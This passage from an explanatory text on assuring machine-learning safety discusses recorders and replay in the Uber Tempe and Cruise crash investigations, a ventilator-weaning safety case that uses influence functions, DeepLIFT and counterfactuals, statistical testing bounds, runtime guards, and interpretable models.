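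Engineers can also use recorded data to test a different system. Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact, according to Fortune (2019). But once the new software brakes, the recorded images no longer match what the cameras would have recorded from a slower car, so engineers have to simulate what would have happened next.

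Volvo ran such a simulation of its own emergency braking, which Uber's system had switched off. The simulated SUV avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so these results are probably optimistic.

Even an exact replay can fail for several reasons. One is that a tracker's output depends on earlier frames, so engineers need either its stored state or a recording that goes back to the start of the track. If the recorder keeps only the last 15 seconds of a 40-second track, the replayed tracker will have less history than the original. Saving the tracker's state every ten seconds would solve this with little overhead. Uber's system also gave priority to more recent observations, so a replay would need the sensor readings' arrival times.

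Some hardware can also give slightly different results when it repeats a calculation. Graphics processors split long sums into parts and may add them in a different order on each run. The order can matter because computers round the result of each addition. In two-byte floating-point arithmetic, the next number after 2,048 is 2,050, and 2,048 + 1 is rounded back to 2,048. So (2,048 + 1) + 1 gives 2,048, while 2,048 + (1 + 1) gives 2,050. Such differences are usually harmless, but near the boundary between two classes they could change which class the system chooses. In Uber's system, a change of class could also have erased the object's history.

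Hardware faults are more serious, because a replay on a healthy computer can hide them. Suppose a fault in an aircraft's computer corrupts one weight, and the landing network places a runway corner 50 pixels from its true position. When the same image is replayed on a healthy computer, the network places the corner correctly. An investigator with only the inputs would conclude that the network had worked correctly during the flight, whereas a stored output would reveal the mismatch. Stored activations could also help show where in the network the two calculations began to differ.

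Finally, the inputs may be missing or altered. A recorder can drop pictures when it is overloaded. Many compression methods also change pixel values slightly, so the network doesn't receive quite the same picture on replay as it did originally.

The landing network of Valentin and colleagues shows how much storage each choice needs. It describes each picture with 256 patches of 384 numbers. At two bytes per number and 10 pictures a second, an hour takes

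256 × 384 × 2 × 10 × 3,600 ≈ 7.1 billion bytes, or about 7 gigabytes.

Storing the sparse codes instead, meaning the eight atoms in each patch and their weights, takes four bytes per atom:

256 × 8 × 4 × 10 × 3,600 ≈ 0.3 billion bytes, or about 0.3 gigabytes.

| Stored data, at 10 pictures a second | Gigabytes per hour | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed colour pictures from a 12-megapixel camera | 1,300 | Replaying everything, including the cropping of the picture |
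| The 224 by 224 pixel crops that the network receives | 5.4 | Recomputing every layer of the network |
| Embeddings from one layer | 7.1 | Checking that layer directly and recomputing the corners |
| Eight sparse codes per patch | 0.3 | Seeing which features were active |
| The positions of the four corners | 0.001 | Checking the final answer |

The crops take less space than the embeddings and are more informative, since engineers can recompute every layer from them. It therefore makes sense to store the crops and the outputs, along with the sparse codes as a check that adds little overhead. Engineers can be more confident in the rest of the replay if the replayed codes match the stored ones, and should look for a fault or a wrong model version if they don't.

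Sparse codes can't replace the crops. They leave out the part of each embedding that the eight atoms don't capture, and nobody can interpret them without the dictionary for that version of the network. But the crops can't show whether the earlier stage cropped the right part of the picture, so recording an occasional full picture would help.

A landing system would need little storage, since ten minutes of image crops and embeddings would take up about 2 gigabytes. A system that processes full images throughout a long flight would produce terabytes, so it would probably need triggers and compression.

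### What a traceable record needs

To trace a result back to its causes, investigators need:

- **The time of every entry, from a shared clock.** In Tempe, a slight communication delay left it unclear whether the SUV had begun its planned slowdown before the driver took the wheel.
- **The exact versions** of the model, the other software, the hardware, the maps and the sensor calibration.
- **The inputs as the model received them**, with enough of the original data to check any cropping or correction.
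- **Anything the system remembered** from earlier inputs, such as tracks.
- **The outputs, confidence scores and named intermediate results**, such as an object's class or the planned path.
- **The monitors' results**, along with the thresholds in force at the time.
- **What the user saw, heard and did**, including any warning and the response to it.
- **Faults and gaps**, such as restarts and missing pictures. Otherwise, nobody can tell a period without problems from one without data.
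- **Links to the requirements, the training data and the training run.** The appliedAI Institute suggests unique identifiers for datasets and runs.

A second, independent recording also helps investigators check the first. The Volvo's own modules stored some of the same motion data as Uber's system, and investigators confirmed that the two agreed. However, they could not use the modules to confirm how Uber's system had classified Herzberg.

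Investigators can use the links to requirements to correct more than the single fault that caused an accident. The system in Tempe reported no sensor or system failures, so replacing parts would not have helped. Investigators traced the problem to the design, which did not account for a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk.

### Privacy and access

Filming a worker's face throughout a shift is intrusive, and so is recording conversations in a cockpit or control room. The Omnibus confirms that EU data protection law still applies to personal data processed under the AI Act, so a company can't justify keeping all its videos indefinitely just by calling them a safety log.

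Recordings can also lead to dismissals. Uber caught 18 drivers breaking its phone policy, then retrained nine and dismissed nine. Using a phone while driving is a serious violation, but workers who expect every recording to count against them may resist cameras or stop reporting their mistakes. EASA limits its guidance on accident investigation to official safety investigations, which aim to prevent accidents and not to establish individual responsibility. An employer or a prosecutor could still want the same video, so companies need clear rules on who may use it and for what.

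Companies can reduce the intrusion by storing only the direction of a person's gaze, or by deleting video after a few days unless an incident occurs. An accurate gaze log could have shown how often the Tempe driver looked down, but it wouldn't have shown her taking a phone out of her backpack before the trip and placing it in the centre console. Deleting video quickly would make it harder to notice a habit that developed over weeks.

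Investigators also need access to the recorded data, and they often depend on the company they are investigating for it. Uber gave the NTSB a comprehensive dataset and, on request, a playback of the sensor data. EASA asks companies to supply the tools and documentation needed to read recorded data, which would help investigators check the company's interpretation.

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, but then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. The engineering firm Exponent, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that the system had mistaken the collision for a side impact and therefore pulled over instead of staying where it was. As in Tempe, the system's internal classification explained behaviour that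 the video alone could not.

The recordings also covered the dragging, but regulators didn't get a full account at first. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said Cruise had initially shown it only the video up to the first stop. Cruise disputed this. The department suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. In 2024, Cruise admitted to US prosecutors that it had given federal regulators a false report that left out the dragging.

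## Weaning patients from ventilators: what explanations can prove in a safety case

Recordings help investigators explain a failure, but before a system enters use, its developers have to show that failures will be rare or mild enough to accept. In many industries they do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2022) presents part of a safety case for a model that advises when to take a patient off a ventilator, and marks where explanations supply the evidence.

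### The model and its data

A patient who can't breathe unaided has a tube in the windpipe, connected to a ventilator. Clinicians who remove the tube (extubation) too early may have to put it back urgently, but waiting too long prolongs the patient's discomfort and risk of pneumonia. The safety requirement is therefore that the "prediction of readiness for extubation is timely".

The model is a convolutional network that takes 25 facts about a patient, such as age, heart rate and ventilator settings, and predicts whether the patient will be ready for weaning within the next hour. The data come from MIMIC-III, a freely accessible database of intensive-care records. In *Artificial intelligence explainability*, McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021) describe the same task with 1,839 hospital admissions for training, 229 for tuning and 231 for testing.

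The network reached an AUROC of 0.923. Logistic regression, a weighted sum that people can read directly, reached 0.827, and a decision tree 0.808. Among 1,000 random pairs, each with one patient who was ready and one who wasn't, the network would rank about 77 in the wrong order and logistic regression about 173. Jia and colleagues chose the network because of this gap and used three explanation methods to compensate for its opacity.

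### Which training patients misled the model

Some patients in the records needed their breathing tube put back within 48 hours of its removal. Clinicians may have removed it too early, and a model trained on these failed extubations could learn to do the same. Jia and colleagues trained one version of the network with these patients and one without. Accuracy hardly differed, so they examined a test patient on whom the two versions disagreed. The correct decision was to keep the tube in, and the version trained with the failed extubations got it wrong.

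They then used influence functions, which estimate how much each training example z helped or harmed a prediction, without retraining the network:

influence of z = ∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the loss (the error that training minimises), ∇L gives its rate of change with each weight, and H contains the second derivatives of the average training loss. A positive result means the example helped.

An invented model has a single weight, θ, and predicts θ for everyone. With L = ½(θ − z)² and training values of 3, 4 and 8, the trained θ is their average, 5. The test value is 4, so ∇L(test) = 5 − 4 = 1, and H = 1. The influence of the 8 is 5 − 8 = −3, and that of the 3 is 5 − 3 = 2. The signs match the results of retraining. The prediction falls to 3.5 and the error shrinks from 1 to 0.5 when the 8 is removed, while the error grows to 2 when only the 3 is removed.

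For the ventilator patient, three of the 15 most harmful training examples were failed extubations. Among the failed extubations with a large influence, more were harmful than helpful. Jia and colleagues left these patients out of the training data.

The decision was reasonable, but the evidence for it was thin. It came from one test patient, chosen because the versions disagreed, and three out of 15 is remarkable only if failed extubations made up much less than a fifth of the training data. The decision also removes patients whose timing was probably hardest to judge, so a full safety case should report the model's performance on such patients separately.

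### Whether the model uses the right facts

DeepLIFT measures how much each input contributes to a prediction. It compares each unit's activation with its activation for a reference input, here a patient with the lowest recorded value of every feature, and divides the difference in output among the inputs. On average across the dataset, the most important features were the patient's level of sedation, the share of oxygen in the air supplied, the ventilator's mode and two airway pressures. Clinicians also consider these features, and several appear on a published weaning checklist. Ethnicity, gender and age scored close to zero.

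The best argument for this kind of evidence comes from the 2021 paper, in which McDermid and colleagues compared the convolutional network with a deep network of another design. The convolutional network was 86.5% accurate and the other 87.1%, so a regulator with only those figures would have had no reason to prefer the convolutional network. DeepLIFT showed that the other network gave more weight to age and gender, and less to the depth of breaths and the ventilator's mode. The comparison didn't test whether the convolutional network is safer for new patients.

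An average score near zero does not prove that the model ignores a feature, because positive and negative scores can cancel. If age raised the prediction by 0.2 for half the patients and lowered it by 0.2 for the rest, its average score would be zero. McDermid and colleagues also warn that a model can treat ethnic groups unequally even if it ignores ethnicity.

### How much has to change to reverse the answer

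The third method, DiCE, searches for counterfactuals, which are versions of a patient that differ in a few features and get the opposite prediction. In an example from Jia and colleagues, the network's output for a 78-year-old woman was 0.93, where anything above 0.5 means that ventilation should continue. DiCE found three counterfactuals for her, two that changed five features and one that changed nine.

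Jia and colleagues take the minimum of five changes as a sign of robustness for this patient, and say that a robustness score would need many more patients. Even for this patient, a claim of robustness needs proof that no smaller set of changes would reverse the prediction, which the search does not provide. All three counterfactuals lower the same pressure setting from 10 to 5, change the ventilator's mode and add a successful breathing trial. Those three changes alone might reverse the prediction, and an engineer could check by running the network once.

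### The argument as claims and evidence

The safety case breaks its main claim, that the model meets the requirement, into smaller claims. The last column of this table lists gaps, only some of which Jia and colleagues mention.

| Claim | Evidence | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| The data are accurate, complete, balanced and relevant | None in this study | The whole argument |
| The choice of model balances performance and explainability | AUROC of six types of model | Stronger interpretable models to compare with |
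| Training reflects the safety requirement | Influence functions | Reasons for the other training choices |
| The software is correct and repeatable | None in this study | Conventional software checks |
| The model performs well | AUROC | Evidence that its advice is timely |
| The model is robust | Counterfactuals for one patient | Many more patients, and a proven minimum change |
| Predictions rest on valid clinical factors | DeepLIFT, medical literature, clinicians' opinions | Checks that the ranking is true of the network |

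Explanations thus partly support three of the seven claims. They can't show how often the model will be wrong. They also can't show that its advice is timely, which is the actual requirement. The records show when clinicians removed the tube, but they might have been able to remove it safely sooner. If a hospital tended to wait a day too long, a model that reproduced this delay would score well, and its DeepLIFT ranking would still look sensible.

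More generally, McDermid and colleagues point out that an explanation can show that the network gives sedation a large weight, but people have to justify why that weight is right. Jia and colleagues conclude that explanation methods are valuable but "not sufficient in themselves to assure safety", and that approval will often require clinical trials as well. The 15 experts interviewed for *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* also found the methods useful for exposing biases and failures, but expected them to have a limited effect on certification, which needs complete and correct information.

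### In use and after an incident

Once the model is in use, a counterfactual could show a clinician what is keeping a patient from being extubated, but it could also mislead. One of the woman's counterfactuals lowers her oxygen from 100% to 40%. Turning down the oxygen might change the network's output without making her any readier to breathe alone, because a counterfactual describes the model rather than the patient. Jia and colleagues intend counterfactuals only to draw attention to relevant facts. Nobody had yet used the model on a ward. A safety case also couldn't assume that clinicians would notice wrong advice, since they often follow it in experiments.

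After an incident, explanations can support a narrower claim about one prediction. Suppose a patient needs the breathing tube back an hour after the model advised removing it. Investigators could rerun the stored inputs and find that an outdated oxygen reading had changed the model's advice. This would be evidence about the cause and a reason to revise the claim about data quality. It wouldn't show whether the clinician relied on the model, or whether waiting would have been better for the patient.

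*Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* would put such evidence into documents that the British health service already requires. For example, explanations of the whole model would go into the hazard log, and explanations of single cases into the risk management file. The paper's plan to keep monitoring explanations after release is a good idea, since a ranking can shift before accuracy visibly drops. So far the proposal's only example is a simulated sepsis alarm.

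### The case for guards

In *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, Alwyn Goodloe of NASA doubts that explanations belong in a safety case at all. Data for investigators helps after an accident, details for developers help with debugging, and explanations for users may build trust that the system doesn't deserve. Goodloe argues that none of these clearly improves assurance, which depends on a specification precise enough to check. The ventilator study partly answers this objection, because DeepLIFT revealed a difference between the two networks that their accuracy figures didn't show. But Goodloe is right that improving a product doesn't prove it safe.

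*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024, revised June 2025) makes the most thorough case against relying on the learned component. Critical systems have to fail so rarely that testing can't show they are reliable enough. Engineers of conventional systems fill the gap with a near-complete understanding of the design, which gives them grounds to believe that it contains no faults. Nobody understands a trained network that well, and Bloomfield and Rushby think recent progress in finding concepts inside networks falls well short. They therefore argue that safety should rest on simpler, conventionally built components that check the network and overrule it. For example, a drone can fly under the control of any network if a conventional navigation system keeps it inside a permitted block of airspace.

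They do give explanations one role, which doesn't require an explanation to be faithful. If a system gives reasons along with its answer, a conventional program can check those reasons against the rules. For the ventilator, the program could block the advice "ready" unless the patient was awake, needed little oxygen and had passed a breathing trial, regardless of how the network had arrived at its answer.

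Such a guard would prevent some early extubations but no late ones. To detect late ones, it would have to determine when the patient was ready, which is the network's task. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge the same difficulty for self-driving cars, where a guard without machine learning can do little more than brake for obstacles, and one that recognises pedestrians needs its own network. They propose adding a second, differently built learned system to handle most problems, so that the crude but well-understood guard rarely has to act.

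The layers help less if they tend to fail on the same cases. Two systems that each fail once in 10,000 cases would fail together once in 100 million if their failures were independent. Suppose instead that one case in 1,000 is hard, such as a pedestrian in fog, and that each system fails on 10% of the hard cases and never otherwise. Each still fails once in 10,000 cases, but they fail together in 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.1 of cases, or once in 100,000. Bloomfield and Rushby say that testing cannot feasibly confirm independence.

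### How far testing can go

If a system fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

p ≈ 3/n

as the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after n trials without a failure. To support a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, a company would need 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would take 340 years. One failure along the way would raise the requirement to 4.7 billion hours. Bloomfield and Rushby use a milder rule, that after n hours without a failure the chance of another n is about even, and still arrive at 115,000 years.

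Test hours count as evidence only if the tests represent real use, someone can reliably recognise a failure, and the system stays the same. Strictly speaking, retraining the network resets the count to zero.

Conventional systems need less testing than these numbers suggest because engineers already have confidence in the design. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that if engineers have good reason to be 95% sure that a design has no faults, n hours without a failure justify expecting about 10n more. They could then approve a new aircraft system for its first 100,000 hours after 10,000 hours of testing, and extend the approval as experience accumulates. For most networks, explanations can't justify that 95% confidence, because the network certainly has faults. The ventilator model, for example, is wrong about 13% of the time, and explaining its errors doesn't make it fault-free.

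### The case for statistical guarantees

Some developers think this is the wrong question. Luuk van Dijk, chief executive of Daedalean, told Aviation Today (2020) that worrying about unpredictability is "a bit of a red herring", because the finished system is perfectly reproducible. In his view, a company has to show that its data represent the real world. In a September 2022 video, also called *Explainable AI*, Daedalean rejects explanation as a way to make neural networks fit the existing software standard. It would instead prove how well the network generalises and measure the gap between laboratory data and real conditions. According to an Avionics News (2023) report on Daedalean's work with EASA, the permitted error rate would depend on how critical the function is.

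This position has real strengths. Engineers already build safe systems from sensors with known error rates, and a saliency map won't give them an error rate. For a model that the team chose before seeing the test set, a standard guarantee says that with 95% confidence

true error ≤ test error + √(ln 20 / 2n)

If the ventilator network made one prediction for each of the 231 test admissions and got 13.5% wrong, its true error would be at most 21.6%, which is the observed 13.5% plus a margin of 8.1 percentage points. Reducing the margin to one percentage point would take about 15,000 patients.

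The guarantee assumes that the examples are independent and that patients in use come from the same distribution as the test patients. Gerchinovitz, in *Fondements théoriques du deep learning*, calls these assumptions strong, but necessary for a meaningful guarantee from limited data. Both are doubtful on a ward. Hourly readings from one patient resemble each other, so 100 of them provide far less information than readings from 100 different patients. The system may also be used at a hospital whose patients and equipment differ from those in the test.

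Explanations can help the statistical argument here. DeepLIFT ranked the ventilator's mode third among the model's inputs, and the names of modes, such as AutoFlow, vary between manufacturers. From the ranking, a hospital with other ventilators would know to check that input first. A guarantee calculated at the original hospital would not reveal the problem.

Newer theory makes such guarantees easier to obtain but doesn't remove the assumptions. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) derives them for an existing network through a surrogate model that is easier to certify, without changing the network or its training. For example, if the surrogate is wrong on at most 5% of inputs and the two models disagree on at most 2%, the network is wrong on at most 7%. That could support a limit of one failure in 10 uses, but it is far above 10⁻⁹.

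### The case for models that people can read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, rejects the York group's choice. She argues that developers should build models people can understand directly wherever a mistake can ruin or end a life, in computer vision as well as in medicine and criminal justice. An explanation added afterwards must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model exactly could replace it. A safety case that used such an explanation would have to defend both it and the model. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) goes further, doubting that a high-stakes decision ever requires a black box. In one of its examples, Google used an outside company's secret model instead of the official air quality index during California's 2018 wildfires.

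The Burden of Proof's *The Explainability Trilemma* discusses a theorem that an explanation simpler than the model must differ from it on some input. The differences may be limited to inputs that never occur in practice, but somebody has to show this.

Jia and colleagues reply that performance matters for safety too, and that they would prefer the interpretable model if it performed about as well. Giving up the network would more than double the number of wrongly ordered pairs. Their comparison isn't quite fair to Rudin, though, because they name additive models as interpretable but didn't test one, and results in this work vary a good deal with the design. A plain neural network scored 0.784 in 2022, while the deep network in the 2021 paper scored over 0.93.

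Ledent and Liu (2025), in *Explainable Neural Networks with Guarantees*, offer the kind of model that the comparison lacks. It adds up a small number of learned curves, each of which depends on one input:

prediction = c₁g₁(oxygen) + c₂g₂(sedation) + …

A clinician could look at each curve and object if, for example, more oxygen made a patient seem readier to come off the ventilator. The number of examples needed for the model's guarantee grows mainly with the number of inputs it selects, and only slowly with the number available. The model can't capture that a pressure setting is harmless in an alert patient but worrying in a sedated one, unless somebody adds the combination of pressure and sedation as an input. This kind of model would be nearly useless for camera images, because no single pixel has a fixed meaning.

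Being able to read a model doesn't guarantee that people will check it carefully either. In the apartment-price experiments, people who could see the formula were less able to correct its worst mistake than people who couldn't.

### Matching the argument to the risk

The positions conflict less once the permitted failure rate is fixed. This table uses aviation's customary limits for large aircraft, and its last column is a judgement rather than a rule.

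| Worst effect of a failure | Limit per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | What could carry the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | Statistical testing, with explanations to look for shortcuts |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | The same, with runtime monitors and fleet data, or a readable model if it performs as well |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | A conventional guard that works without the network |
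| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | The same, or a complete check of the network against known answers |

The first two rows are also where EASA currently accepts machine learning. Explanations are most useful there, because a 3,000-hour test is feasible but can easily miss a shortcut. In the last two rows, explanations can still help engineers improve the network, but the safety case shouldn't depend on them.

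The ventilator model doesn't fit into the table because medicine sets no such hourly limits. With an error rate of 13%, it could be used only for advice, and the safety argument would have to rest on a clinical trial of the model and its users together. Developers should try a readable model first, because the inputs are 25 named facts rather than pixels.

A complete check is possible only where the right answers already exist, as with the collision-avoidance tables. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* describes an earlier version of this check that also covered the states between the table's points. Its developers divided the states into 304,000 boxes, used proof tools to compare the network with the table across each whole box, and stored every box for which the proof failed. They managed this only for fixed aircraft speeds and a single time to collision.

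Research on camera systems at the highest assurance level, DAL A, is at an early stage. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, published in July 2026, applies a method called Overarching Properties to a learned system at that level. As Bloomfield and Rushby summarise it, the method requires that the specification captures what people need, that the implementation matches the specification, and that anything in the implementation beyond the requirements is harmless. The third condition is especially demanding for a neural network, because its weights don't trace to requirements.
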